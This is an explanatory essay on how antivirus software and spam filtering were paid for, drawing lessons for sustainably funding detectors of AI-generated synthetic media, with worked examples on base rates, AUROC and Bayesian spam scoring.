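# Funding the Detection of Synthetic Media: Lessons from Antivirus Software and Spam Filtering

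## Malware, spam and synthetic media: the terms and the comparison

Antivirus software and spam filters separate hostile files and messages from ordinary ones. Both have existed for decades, and both work against people who change their methods once a defence starts to work. Since about 2018, researchers and companies have been building similar tools to detect images, audio, video and text generated by artificial intelligence (AI). All of these tools become less effective unless their developers keep updating them. The updates cost money every year, and it is unclear who will keep paying for them in the case of AI-content detectors.

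Malware is software that does something its victim never agreed to, such as stealing passwords or encrypting files for ransom. Antivirus software is named after one kind of malware, the computer virus, which copies itself from program to program. Spam is any bulk message, such as an email, that the recipient did not ask for. It is usually an advertisement or a fraud. Because the definition depends on consent, the same newsletter can be spam to one recipient but not to another who signed up for it.

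Synthetic media means images, audio, video or text that AI has generated or substantially altered. A generator is the model or service that makes it. A deepfake is synthetic media that passes for a real person or event. Under the practical test in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026), the item must be plausible enough to create "a credible false impression about who did what, when, or where". A cloned voice ordering a bank transfer passes this test, but a cropped photograph does not. A news picture in which someone has digitally thinned the crowd is a borderline case.

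Synthetic media may be satire, art or a dubbed podcast, so correctly identifying a video as synthetic does not settle whether anyone should act on it. This problem seldom arises with antivirus software, because malware is hostile by definition.

### What a detector does

A detector takes in an item (a file, an email, a live call), computes a score, compares it with a threshold and triggers an action. In the simplest antivirus program, the score is a yes or no, depending on whether the file contains a signature, a stored pattern that identifies one known piece of malware. Detectors of synthetic media mostly use neural networks, programs that learn from large sets of real and fake examples to pick up traces such as an unnatural sound spectrum or lip movements that do not fit the speech. These detectors produce a probability, and *‘This Isn’t Funny Anymore’* (Brody, 2025) describes companies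 that give their clients grades such as "strong", "medium" and "weak" instead of a verdict.

The operator chooses the detector's threshold and what to do with flagged items. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) explains that a social media platform can remove a flagged item, label it or show it to fewer people. The platform can also wait for a human reviewer, or just count the flags to learn how common fakes are. The setting matters as much as the software. A forensic expert may spend days on one video that could sway an election, while a platform may run its detector billions of times without anyone checking the results.

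### Errors and base rates

A detector can make two kinds of mistake: a false positive, when it labels a genuine item fake, and a false negative, when it labels a fake item genuine. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-founded a detection company, explains both in Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*. The true positive rate is the share of fakes that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of genuine items that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging an item raises both rates.

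How much a flag is worth depends on a further number, the base rate: the share of all checked items that are in fact fake. Suppose a platform checks a million videos, of which 1,000 are fake, a base rate of 0.1%. Its detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 900 of the fakes, and it also flags 1% of the 999,000 genuine videos, which is 9,990. Only about one flag in twelve is correct. In general, with base rate *b*, the share of correct flags is

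TPR × *b* / (TPR × *b* + FPR × (1 − *b*)),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The table keeps the same detector and the same million videos and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | Fakes flagged | Genuine videos flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 50% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

Real base rates vary at least this much. Leibowicz and colleagues wrote in 2021 of millions of non-synthetic videos for every synthetic one. Fakes have multiplied since then. The security firm DeepStrike estimated that there were about 500,000 deepfakes online in 2023 and 8 million in 2025, in figures published by the University at Buffalo (2026). In October 2026 CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* gave Farid's estimate that half of the widely viewed content on the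 internet is fake. These figures conflict less than they appear to because they cover different sets of content. A fact-checker who examines only viral content, or a bank that examines only suspicious calls, encounters far more fakes per item checked than a platform that scans every upload, including family videos.

Each false positive wastes a reviewer's time and reduces users' trust in the platform. When researchers announced a detector with 97% accuracy in 2019, Delip Rao of the AI Foundation pointed out to The Verge that Facebook received around 350 million images a day. At that volume, a 3% error rate would mean roughly ten million mistakes a day. Farid compares a detector that keeps flagging real media as fake to car alarms, which everyone ignores.

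Researchers often report a detector's quality as its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it scores a random fake above a random genuine item. If two fakes score 0.9 and 0.4, and two genuine videos score 0.6 and 0.1, the fake scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a fake and a genuine video, so the AUROC is 75%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold or on the base rate of fakes, so a detector with an excellent AUROC may still produce mostly false alarms when fakes are rare.

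### Costs that fall on other people

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than whoever makes the decision. The owner of an infected computer that sends spam may barely notice, while thousands of strangers have to delete the messages. Likewise, the operator of a site that hosts a fake sexual image of a real person does not bear the harm to that person. Whoever could most easily stop the harm may therefore gain little by paying to stop it.

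Detectors create an externality among defenders too. Each use of a detector can show attackers what gets caught, which makes the detector less likely to work next time. The more accessible detection technology becomes, the more easily people can get round it, a problem Leibowicz and colleagues call the detection dilemma. A newsroom that publishes every finding from its detector may make the tool less effective for other newsrooms that depend on it.

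Free riding means using a shared good without contributing to it. If companies pool samples of new malware, a company can save money by using the pool without adding to it. If enough companies do this, the pool stops receiving new samples.

Bundling means supplying a defence as part of a larger product, with no separate price. Ben Colman, who runs the detection company Reality Defender, expects deepfake detection to be bundled. He told Brody that people once bought an antivirus program and scanned their files by hand, whereas email services now scan automatically. His forecast is a vendor's hope, but the change he describes in the older industry is real. The seller of the larger product has to cover the cost of a bundled defence.

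### Three ways to defend

Detection is one of three broad ways to defend against hostile content. It means judging the content itself. The other two are verifying where the content came from, and acting on the channel that carries it and the supplier behind it.

Verifying origin relies on provenance, meaning evidence of where an item came from and how it was changed. Gazis and colleagues describe this as a shift from asking "does it look fake?" to asking "where did this come from?". A camera or editing program attaches a digital signature, a cryptographic seal that others can check, much as a browser checks a web page's certificate. (This is different from a virus signature.) The best-known records of this kind are Content Credentials, which follow a standard called C2PA. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Deep Fakes* (2019), Jay Stokes of Microsoft Research warned that the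 scheme is brittle, because if someone steals a certificate, the issuer must revoke it on every camera and send out a new one. A missing signature is also weak evidence that a photograph is fake, since many genuine photographs have none.

An alternative is to verify the person instead of the file. At the same workshop, Wenke Lee of the Georgia Institute of Technology asked whether it might be better to stop trying to detect fakes and instead give callers random biometric challenges, which an impostor would struggle to pass.

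A watermark is a hidden signal that a generator puts into its output so that a matching tool can recognise it later. Watermarking works only if the generator's maker cooperates, though from outside it resembles detection. Leibowicz and colleagues argue that finding a deliberately added mark is far easier than inferring that an item is synthetic, and that app stores could require such marks. They expect this to stop a school bully with a consumer app but not a state's intelligence service.

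Defenders can act on the channel or the supplier without judging any single item. Email operators do this with blocklists, which are shared lists of senders or addresses whose traffic they refuse. For AI-generated non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), sexual images of real people made without their agreement, Farid would target the few dozen companies that host the material, the Apple and Google app stores, and the payment systems through which its makers earn money. Farid told Scientific American that "You can't go after the content", because a user can make a hundred more images in the next thirty seconds.

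Who pays depends on the approach. Content detection needs new spending whenever generators change. Signing puts work on camera makers and publishers, and action against suppliers puts it on app stores, card networks and courts. These two approaches also change how much detection anyone still needs to buy.

### Deepfakes as viruses, deepfakes as spam

The comparison with antivirus software is almost as old as deepfake detection. In 2018 Siwei Lyu and two co-authors noticed that people in deepfake videos rarely blinked, because the generators had been trained on photographs of people with open eyes, but within months new deepfakes showed people blinking. Hao Li of the University of Southern California and colleagues retold the episode in a 2019 paper, and The Verge summed up their view as a "virus / anti-virus dynamic". Shehzeen Hussain, a computer engineering researcher at the University of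 California San Diego, later said in Digital Trends' *Inside the rapidly escalating war between deepfakes and deepfake detectors* that generation and detection "closely follow the virus and antivirus dynamics".

*Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes a repeating cycle in which a security firm discovers new malware and writes a signature for it, and the malware's developers then make small changes until the signature no longer matches.

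Comparisons with spam are more optimistic and come more often from vendors. In 2025, SecurityWeek reported that Balasubramaniyan, chief executive of the voice-security company Pindrop, thinks deepfakes may someday be brought under control like email spam, which once threatened to make email useless.

In Brookings' *Fighting deepfakes when detection fails* (2019), Alex Engler called the analogy with cybersecurity "overly optimistic." In cybersecurity, the advantage keeps shifting between attackers and defenders. Engler argued that deepfakes, however, "can be literally perfect", which would leave automated detection nothing to find, and guessed that this would happen within a decade. Leibowicz and colleagues made the same distinction in 2021. Even Byman and colleagues, who drew the comparison with malware, warned that detection may become infeasible, or too demanding to compute quickly and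 at scale, as quoted in Northwestern Engineering's *Deepfake Challenges ‘Will Only Grow’* (2023).

Part of the forecast has come true. In January 2026 Lyu, of the blinking study, wrote for the University at Buffalo that in low-resolution video calls and on social media, synthetic media now reliably fool nonexpert viewers, and sometimes institutions. But software can pick up traces that people miss, and Engler's end point is reached only when the software fails as well.

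The doubters have good reason to treat the cases differently. Malware has to do something harmful on the victim's machine, and spam has to carry an offer, a link or a telephone number, so the defender always has something to look for. A fake video need not contain anything comparable, because it only has to be watched. Li told The Verge, "Videos are just pixels, ultimately." Fraud that uses a deepfake is closer to the older cases, because the fraudster must ask for money and name an account. The comparison therefore works better for protecting payments than for detecting fake videos.

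The comparison also fits the costs. Antivirus software's successes were short-lived, but customers paid for updates year after year, which shows that an endless race against attackers can support a business. This counters an argument by Gary Stevens, a web developer, who wrote in 2019 in insideHPC's *Sophisticated AI Will Make The Deepfake Problem Much, Much Worse* that spending money on detection algorithms might be "a sucker's bet", since every success is short-lived. Engler's objection is harder to answer, because if the attackers win outright, there is nothing left to sell.

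### What "sustainably funded" means

A detector is sustainably funded if someone with a lasting reason to pay covers its upkeep as well as its first version. Upkeep includes collecting output from new generators, retraining and retesting the software, and teaching people to use it. Brody found that companies issued updates every few weeks, but that most firms in the field were young and investor-backed, and it was not yet clear whether they would last. A research grant, a competition prize or an investment round can pay for a first version, but none of them gives anyone a reason to pay for upkeep years later. A payer has a lasting reason if it loses its own money whenever a fake gets through, if the law requires it to check for fakes, or if the detector helps it sell something else.

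How well a detector works does not determine whether it stays funded. Work on a good detector can end when its grant runs out. Buyers who mainly need to show that they checked can keep a mediocre one on the market for years.

A buyer's willingness to pay for a detector also doesn't prove that it benefits society overall. A bank may gain from a detector that turns away many honest customers, since the customers bear most of the inconvenience. Conversely, a small newsroom or human rights group could do a great deal of public good with a detector but be unable to afford one. Leibowicz and colleagues expected that forensic services for such groups would need outside funding.

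## How antivirus software was paid for

Almost from the start, antivirus companies needed money to maintain their software. They got it from employers and households, and in one notorious case from companies that bought users' browsing histories. Microsoft now pays for the antivirus program in Windows out of its income from other products.

### Shareware and corporate licences

In 1987 John McAfee, an engineer at the aerospace company Lockheed, began giving out a virus scanner through his electronic bulletin board, a computer that other people could dial into by telephone. The scanner was shareware, which meant that anyone could copy and try it, and those who found it useful were expected to pay later. Quittner (1992), in *Software Hard Sell*, put the share of shareware users who paid at about 10%.

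Employers supplied most of the money. According to Jacobson's company history *Network Associates, Inc*, McAfee planned from the beginning for people to try the program at home and take it to work, and for their companies to then buy a licence. A sales agent told Quittner that more than 300 of the 500 largest American companies had bought one, paying $3,250 to $20,000 each, depending on how many PCs they had. Companies had more reason to pay than households, since one infected machine could infect a whole office.

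McAfee's company lost $95,000 in 1989. Two years later it made a profit of $4.3 million on revenue of $6.9 million. It had no boxes to print or ship, and in 1993 it still had only 36 employees. Jacobson notes that electronic distribution also let it send out upgrades almost every month, while most software companies took about 18 months. The free copies cost almost nothing and served as advertising for the licences.

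Fear of viruses helped sales too. In early 1992 McAfee was widely quoted as saying that a virus named Michelangelo might have infected as many as five million computers. One American software retailer told Quittner that its antivirus sales rose by 3,000%. The damage was far smaller than the warnings had suggested. McAfee denied stirring up the scare, but the industry had a lasting problem, because the companies that knew most about the threat also profited when people overestimated it. Twenty years later Anderson, Barton and colleagues, in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), found that published figures persistently overstated the number of attackers and of types of malware.

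Antivirus companies continued to sell corporate licences. Shareware with voluntary payment lost its importance for home users in the 1990s, when McAfee's company and its rivals began selling software in shops and then charging for updates.

### Yearly subscriptions

Symantec, which made Norton AntiVirus, gave buyers one year of updates with the program and then charged them for each further year. The fee paid for new virus signatures, according to Computerworld's *Symantec raises subscription rates* (2001). Symantec's laboratory found 10 to 15 new viruses a day, and programmers wrote a signature for each one and added it to a file that customers downloaded every week. The program warned its owner 30, 15 and 7 days before the subscription ran out. After that it kept running, but its ability to identify viruses would "freeze", in the words of Indiana University's *Why did UITS switch from supporting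 Norton AntiVirus 2000*, and newer viruses could get through.

Annual subscriptions suited antivirus software. Buyers could see that an old list of viruses was losing its value, and vendors received yearly payments for work they had to do every year. Distribution was cheap, so each additional subscriber added much more to revenue than to costs.

The price rose quickly. In 2001 Symantec raised the yearly fee from $3.95 to $9.95, saying it was finding more viruses. McAfee charged $4.95 at the time. By October 2005 a Norton renewal cost $29.99. Seltzer (2005) calculated in *Only Suckers Renew* that the price had risen over 650% in four years. A new copy of the program with a year of updates cost only $10 more than a renewal. Seltzer concluded that Symantec wanted customers to subscribe to the program and updates together, rather than think of the program as something they owned.

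Better upkeep does not explain the whole increase. Seltzer complained that owners of older Norton versions still got routine updates only once a week, while Kaspersky and BitDefender issued theirs at least daily and often hourly. Few households could judge how well or how fast an antivirus program responded, so a company with a familiar brand could charge more even if its updates came more slowly.

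Vendors also came to rely on customers who never actively chose to renew. Symantec and McAfee both renewed subscriptions automatically and charged the customer's credit card. In 2009 each agreed to pay $375,000 to settle an investigation by New York's attorney general, who accused them of hiding the terms at the bottom of long web pages or in the fine print. The Register's *Symantec, McAfee cough up $750,000 on auto-renewals* (2009) pointed out that automatic renewal protects customers from a gap in their updates. It also brings in money from people who have forgotten that they are paying, so a high renewal rate is weak evidence of how much customers value the product.

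### Trial copies on new PCs

Most people choose an antivirus program once, if ever, when they get a new computer. Vendors therefore paid PC makers to install trial copies at the factory. The owner got a few weeks or months of protection and was then asked to pay.

Symantec's *Form 10-K* (2010), its annual report to American regulators, lists agreements with nine of the world's ten largest PC makers. Symantec spent more on some of these deals that year, although it was cutting costs. About 80% of its consumer revenue came through electronic channels, which included preinstalled copies, online sales and renewals.

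The antivirus vendor paid the PC maker a fee to place a trial version on the screen of new PCs. The fee added to the PC maker's thin margin, and the vendor recovered it from owners who subscribed when the trial ended. A rival with a better detector but less money to pay PC makers would reach those customers only if they went looking for it.

The model declined when owners had other options at the end of the trial. By 2016 Symantec reported only a "limited number" of such partnerships, and wrote that some competitors offered their technology for free to gain customers.

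### Free editions

Avast, AVG and Avira, three European companies, built large audiences in the 2000s by giving home users a working antivirus program and updates for free. Some vendors covered the cost from corporate licences, as Anderson and colleagues describe, and McAfee had earlier done much the same. Others relied on a small share of home users upgrading to a paid version.

All three brands now belong to Gen Digital, which grew out of Symantec's consumer business and also owns Norton. Gen Digital's *Form 10-K* (2026) says the free editions provide basic protection and earn money by showing each user paid extras that fit the risks the software has found. Of Gen's about 500 million users, 79 million (16%) are paying customers, though some of them pay for financial products and not for security. Users who pay nothing are still useful to the company because their devices report new threats,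 which improves detection for everyone.

Offering a free edition and selling an upgrade has lasted as a business model because each additional free user costs the vendor very little. The model requires a paid edition worth upgrading to, and it gives the vendor a reason to keep the free edition a little worse than it could be, or to fill it with alarming messages.

### Selling users' data: Avast and Jumpshot

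Avast also made money from its users' browsing histories. Antivirus programs have access to a great deal of information because they have to inspect files and web addresses. Avast had bought a small competitor, Jumpshot, and turned it into an analytics company. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), from 2014 to 2020 more than 100 other companies, including advertisers and data brokers, bought information from Jumpshot that Avast had collected through its antivirus software and browser extensions.

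While selling users' browsing data, Avast told them that its software would "shield your privacy". It said that it removed identifying details first, but the FTC found this inadequate. Some data feeds gave each browser a unique identifier and could list every site visited, with exact times and the user's city. Such a record can reveal a person's religion, illnesses or debts. One contract entitled the advertising group Omnicom to every click made by half of Jumpshot's users in six countries, and allowed it to combine this data with other companies' data on the same people.

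Avast closed Jumpshot in January 2020, after journalists reported on the sales. The FTC announced a settlement in February 2024 and finalised its order that June. The order required Avast to pay $16.5 million and to delete the data it had passed to Jumpshot and any algorithms Jumpshot had derived from it. It also barred Avast from selling browsing data from its own products for advertising.

The business ended because it was exposed, and it might otherwise have gone on for years. Advertisers paid willingly, and users had no way of noticing. The income depended only on how many people had installed Avast, not on how well it detected malware.

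### Microsoft makes protection a default

Microsoft's first attempt at providing antivirus software failed for lack of upkeep. In 1993 it added an antivirus program made by Central Point Software to its operating system, MS-DOS. The first version could scan for 1,234 viruses but had no built-in way to fetch new signatures, so users had to download them from a bulletin board and install them by hand. Microsoft dropped the program after the last stand-alone versions of MS-DOS, and for the next decade Windows users who wanted antivirus software had to get it elsewhere.

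Microsoft returned in stages:

| Year | Product | What Microsoft supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Malicious Software Removal Tool | A free monthly clean-up of common malware, delivered with Windows updates |
| 2006 | Windows Live OneCare | A paid security subscription, which Microsoft withdrew in 2009 |
| 2009 | Security Essentials | A free antivirus program that users had to download |
| 2012 | Defender in Windows 8 | Full antivirus protection, built in and switched on if no other program was running |

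The removal tool was very widely used. Anderson and colleagues cite Microsoft data from more than 600 million machines worldwide, and report that in the first half of 2010 the tool cleaned about 500,000 bots (computers that criminals control remotely through malware) in Britain alone. But it only cleaned machines after infection, which left room for products that tried to prevent infection.

Security Essentials competed directly with those products and had about 30 million users after its first year, by Microsoft's count. Building Defender into Windows 8 mattered more, because owners no longer had to do anything to be protected. In 2019 Microsoft said Defender was the active antivirus program on more than half a billion machines.

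Microsoft could afford to give antivirus software away because it didn't need to profit from it. Infected PCs made Windows slow and unreliable and gave buyers a reason to switch to Apple, so Microsoft benefited from protecting even users who would never have paid for a subscription. By then it also had a channel for delivering updates, which it had lacked in 1993.

Vendors saw early that Microsoft was a threat. Some observers took Symantec's 2005 price increase as "a parting shot" before Microsoft entered the market, according to *Symantec hikes Norton renewal prices*, a news story from that year. The conflict became open in November 2016, when the Russian company Kaspersky complained to Russia's competition authority. In June 2017 Kaspersky took its case to the European Commission and Germany's cartel office. It objected that Windows 10 upgrades switched off rival antivirus programs and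 turned on Defender, and that Microsoft gave vendors too little time to test their software against new versions of Windows and restricted the notices telling customers to renew.

Microsoft replied that most PCs already had compatible antivirus software, and that it had switched off parts of other programs only where those parts did not work with an update. But in August 2017 it agreed to give vendors more time for testing and to let them show their own renewal notices. Kaspersky then withdrew its complaints, though Defender stayed in Windows. The notices mattered because vendors depended on renewals, and Microsoft controlled what customers saw on screen when a subscription ended.

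Defender's effect on its rivals' revenue is harder to measure. Symantec's consumer revenue fell 19%, from $2.06 billion in the financial year 2014 to $1.67 billion in 2016. But PC sales were also falling, other companies were giving away their programs, and Symantec had far fewer deals with PC makers than in 2010. Defender probably contributed to the decline, though these figures don't show by how much. Gen still warns its investors that makers of operating systems add security features "often at no additional cost", which may reduce demand for Gen's products.

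### Where the paid vendors went

Companies kept paying, but for a broader service that includes analysts and investigations as well as detection software. Traditional antivirus software checks files, but an intruder who logs in with a stolen password may never use a malicious file. Endpoint detection and response, the newer approach, continuously records which programs start on each endpoint (a laptop or server), what they change and which addresses they contact. Software and analysts search these records for signs of an intrusion, and can then cut a machine off from the network and trace what the intruder did.

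CrowdStrike, founded in 2011, is among the largest sellers of this service. CrowdStrike (2026) reported revenue of $4.81 billion for the year to January 2026, including $4.56 billion from subscriptions. Growth has since picked up, and revenue in the quarter to July 2026 was $1.47 billion, 26% higher than a year earlier. Half of its customers use six or more modules, so even here a detector is part of a larger package. Microsoft sells a competing service to companies. Much like its rivals, it gives away basic protection and charges for the investigation.

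Consumer antivirus vendors expanded into services that deal with the losses malware and fraud cause. Symantec bought LifeLock, an identity protection company, in 2017. Symantec then sold its corporate business to Broadcom in 2019, merged the rest with Avast in 2022 and took the name Gen. LifeLock monitors credit reports, bank accounts and the markets where criminals sell stolen data. If someone steals a customer's identity, a specialist helps to restore it, and the customer can claim back certain losses and expenses, up to $3 million on some plans. Gen's security products now also screen calls, texts and emails for scams, including some that use deepfakes.

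Gen (2026) reported revenue of $5.0 billion for the year to April 2026. Its Cyber Safety division, which includes antivirus, scam protection and privacy software, brought in $3.34 billion. Revenue from its other division, Trust-Based Solutions, which covers identity protection and personal finance, more than doubled to $1.66 billion, largely because Gen had bought the finance company MoneyLion. Adjusted for such purchases, Cyber Safety grew by 3% and Trust-Based Solutions by 23%, according to MarketBeat.

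The two companies divide their income very differently.

| Latest full financial year | Gen | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.00 billion | $4.81 billion |
| Research and development | $409 million (8% of revenue) | $1,385 million (29%) |
| Sales and marketing | $1,228 million (25%) | $1,831 million (38%) |
| Net result | $973 million profit | $163 million loss |

Gen spends three times as much on finding and keeping customers as on research and development. The table shows that a large, profitable subscription business can devote a small part of its revenue to improving its technology. It can't show what share of a Norton subscription goes to keeping the detector current, because Gen's figures include financial products and research budgets don't cover all of that work. CrowdStrike spends far more on research than Gen, but it still made a loss under standard accounting rules fifteen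 years after its founding.

### The $3.4 billion estimate, and why households paid

Anderson and colleagues estimated in 2012 that the world spent about $3.4 billion a year on antivirus software. The figure is often quoted, but the calculation behind it is rough. From a European survey they assumed that 88% of British households with broadband used antivirus software, and they valued each licence at $10. With about 19 million broadband subscribers, this gives

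0.88 × 19 million × $10 ≈ $170 million a year.

Britain produces about 5% of the world's economic output, so the researchers multiplied the British figure by twenty to get $3.4 billion. This method values every copy at $10, including free ones, regardless of who bore the cost. The estimate therefore reflects the value of the protection in use more than the money vendors received. The researchers urged "utmost caution" with such extrapolations.

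Their other estimates help explain why so many households were willing to pay. A little over one million British households had a machine in a botnet, a network of infected computers, at some point in 2010. The researchers put the cost of cleaning up at $500 million a year, or roughly $450 for each of these households. At that cost, a $10 licence pays for itself if it lowers the yearly risk of infection by about 2.2 percentage points, and a $30 subscription does so if it lowers the risk by 6.7 points. Only about 6% of internet subscribers had an infected machine, but most subscribers already used antivirus software, and nobody knows how high the figure would have been without it.

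The person who bought an antivirus subscription was also the one who would have to repair or replace an infected computer. Subscriptions left gaps in protection against malware that mainly harmed strangers, and free tools from Microsoft and internet providers covered some of those gaps.

A market can also direct money to the wrong defence. Anderson and colleagues compared the $3.4 billion spent on antivirus software with the roughly $400 million spent worldwide on law enforcement against cybercrime. They concluded that society should perhaps spend less on antivirus software and certainly much more on catching criminals, since a small number of gangs were behind many of the attacks. Individuals could buy antivirus software but not the arrest of a gang in another country, so most of the money went to the software.

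### What carries over to synthetic media

People buy subscriptions for protection only if they expect to be harmed. Among the harms of synthetic media, fraud fits this model best. Someone who fears that a scammer will use a cloned voice to talk an elderly parent out of their savings has much the same reason to pay as a PC owner had in 2001, and Gen already sells this kind of protection by subscription.

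The antivirus model, in which users pay for their own protection, fits sexual deepfakes badly. The person in the picture is harmed, but the picture is on other people's devices and websites, where a detector on the victim's own phone can't reach it. Political fakes spread the damage over millions of voters, each of whom loses too little to justify a monthly fee. In both cases the money has to come from someone other than the person at risk, such as a platform, a government or a charity.

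Defender shows what may happen to the part of the market that does work. If Apple and Google built a good detector of cloned voices into their phones, few people would pay for basic call screening, but far more would be protected, including those who would never have bought protection. Independent vendors would have to sell something more, such as insurance against losses or help after a fraud, as Gen does.

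Microsoft had a commercial reason to keep Defender current, since infected PCs damaged its main product. A phone maker has a similar though weaker reason to stop fraudulent calls. A social media company may have no such reason to detect fake videos, because a popular fake attracts viewers just as a genuine video does. It could add a detector to satisfy critics and then neglect it, leaving it, like the scanner in MS-DOS, installed everywhere but out of date.

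People who use free detectors from smaller companies run the same risk as Avast's users did, that the company will sell their data. A program that checks calls for cloned voices needs access to the calls, and one that checks videos needs access to what people watch and send. If few users upgrade to a paid version, this data may be the most valuable thing the company has to sell.

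## How spam filtering was paid for

Most households have never bought a spam filter. Volunteers ran the first blocklists, often at their own expense. Companies then began paying a fee per employee for filtering, and free webmail providers such as Yahoo and Google built filters into the mailbox and paid for them with other income.

### From the sending server to the inbox

A large mail provider filters in stages, starting with the cheapest. When another server connects to deliver a message, the provider can see that server's IP address, the number that identifies it on the internet, before receiving any of the text. It checks the address against a blocklist and can refuse the delivery. Justin Rao and David Reiley, two economists who had worked at Yahoo, report in *The Economics of Spam* (2012) that Yahoo refused 80% of incoming mail in 2011 based on the address alone.

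The lookup normally runs over the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns names such as example.com into IP addresses. Suppose a server at 192.0.2.10 offers a message. The receiving server reverses the four numbers, adds the blocklist's name and looks up 10.2.0.192.blocklist.example. If the address is listed, the reply has the form 127.0.0.x, where the last number shows which part of the list the address is on, as the German news site heise explains in *Blocked out*. Otherwise, the lookup returns an error. Mail servers make DNS queries all day anyway, so the check adds very little work.

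Software then scans the messages that got past this stage, including the headers, the technical lines that record a message's route. It scores each message and puts it in the inbox or the spam folder. Of every 1,000 messages offered to Yahoo in 2011, about 200 reached this more expensive step. Providers may also check whether a message comes from the domain it names.

Users correct the remaining mistakes by reporting spam or moving genuine messages out of the spam folder. Each correction gives the provider a free labelled example, which it uses to retrain its scoring software. The provider can also add the address that sent the spam to its own blocklist, so that it refuses the next message from that server at the first stage.

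### Scoring a message

SpamAssassin, an open-source program that dates from 2001, originally scored messages with rules. A rule might add points for a subject line in capitals, and a message counts as spam if its total passes a threshold. Volunteers maintain the program under the Apache Software Foundation, an American charity. Anyone who runs a mail server can use it without buying a licence, but someone still has to spend time on settings and updates.

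In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) described spending six months writing rules of this sort. Checking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam, with a false positive rate of 1.2%. The last few percent were much harder to catch, and stricter rules flagged more genuine mail. Graham also objected that nobody, including the filter's developer, could say what an email's score meant or how many points a word like "sex" should add.

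Graham's alternative was to calculate a probability from the user's own mail. The program counted how often each word occurred in about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 genuine ones. If a word occurs *b* times in *B* spam messages and *g* times in *G* genuine messages, its spam probability is

*p* = (*b*/*B*) / (*b*/*B* + 2*g*/*G*).

A word that occurs 200 times in the spam and 10 times in the genuine mail gets a probability of 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.005), or about 0.91. Graham's formula doubles the count of genuine uses to reduce false positives, because most users would find missing a genuine message about ten times worse than receiving a spam. The program keeps every probability between 0.01 and 0.99, leaves very rare words out of the table, and assigns 0.4 to any word not in the table.

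When a new message arrives, the program picks the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

*P* = *p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₙ / (*p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₙ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)).

In Graham's mail "sex" had a probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99. A message that contained both, and no other evidence, would score

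(0.97 × 0.99) / (0.97 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.01) = 0.9603 / 0.9606 ≈ 99.97%.

Graham treated anything above 90% as spam. Adding the words "perl" and "python", the names of two programming languages, would lower the message's result to about 25%, and it would reach the inbox. Each word had a spam probability of 0.01 because it was common in Graham's genuine mail and rare in spam. One real advertisement got through this way because it happened to mention several programming languages and the name of one of Graham's friends.

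The 99.97% figure is less exact than it looks because the formula treats the words as independent evidence, although "sex" and "sexy" tend to occur together. The formula also leaves out the base rate, in effect assuming that half of all mail is spam. The filter still sorted one person's mail very well, missing fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and flagging no genuine ones. In a talk the next year, *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham (2003) acknowledged that the idea was not new and credited two papers from a 1998 conference.

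Bayesian filtering made upkeep much cheaper. Symantec needed programmers to write a signature for each new virus, but a Bayesian filter's user only had to delete a message with the button that marked it as spam, and the program recalculated its table of word probabilities. If a spammer misspelt a word to get past a rule, the misspelling soon became stronger evidence of spam than the original word, because it hardly ever occurred in genuine mail.

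### Who paid for the blocklists

Blocklists needed people to investigate complaints, servers to answer queries, and lawyers. The Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS), an American non-profit, ran several of the early ones. Margie Arbon (2001) of MAPS wrote in *Affects of the balkanization of mail blacklisting*, a message to a network operators' mailing list, that the lists had cost several million dollars in operating and legal expenses. She said 99% of this had come from "Dave" and "Paul", meaning Dave Rand and Paul Vixie.

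MAPS had tried to earn money from an enhanced list and from handling abuse complaints for other companies. But the organisations that could best afford these services kept using the free lists, and some internet service providers (ISPs) sent tens of millions of queries a day. In the summer of 2001, MAPS closed its lists to anyone who had not made an arrangement with it. Most medium-sized networks would pay about $0.05 per user per year, so an ISP with 100,000 customers would owe about $5,000 a year.

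The Register's *MAPS to start charging for anti-spam list* (2001) gave a less flattering explanation, guessing that MAPS was exploiting the monopoly it gained when its main rival, ORBS, shut down after a court case. Arbon was defending an employer, but a five-cent fee looks more like an attempt to cover costs than a monopolist's price.

Charging created a new problem because volunteers supplied part of the data. One volunteer complained on a mailing list of RIPE, a forum of European network operators. They had reported more than 200 open relays, mail servers that forward messages from anyone to anyone, and would now have to pay to see the results. They said they would "be less inclined to contribute to a paid subscription service" and offered to publish a separate list for free.

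MAPS did not survive as a non-profit. Kelkea bought its assets in 2004, according to SC Media's *Trend reels in Kelkea for phishing fun*, and supplied filtering to ISPs including AOL. In June 2005 the antivirus company Trend Micro bought Kelkea for an undisclosed sum, as reported in eWeek's *Trend Micro Picks Up Online Reputation Company Kelkea* (2005).

Spamhaus found a way to charge that has lasted much longer. Steve Linford founded it in London in 1998, and it launched its first blocklist in 2001, according to Spamhaus' *Protecting users since 1998*. In June 2004 Linford announced that large ISPs and companies would pay between $190 and $14,500 a year for a direct copy of the data, while queries to the public servers would stay free. *On Futureproofing Spamhaus* (BMcWilliams, 2004) summarised the plan on the technology site Slashdot.

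The same division still applies. Small and medium-sized organisations can query Spamhaus's lists free for non-commercial purposes, but ISPs and sellers of spam filters must subscribe. Free users must send their queries from a network that Spamhaus can identify, which makes it hard for a large company to pass as many small ones. A partner company, Spamhaus Technology, sells the data, while Spamhaus itself remains a non-profit, now based in Andorra. By its own count, Spamhaus protects 4.5 billion people, a figure that includes everyone whose provider uses the lists.

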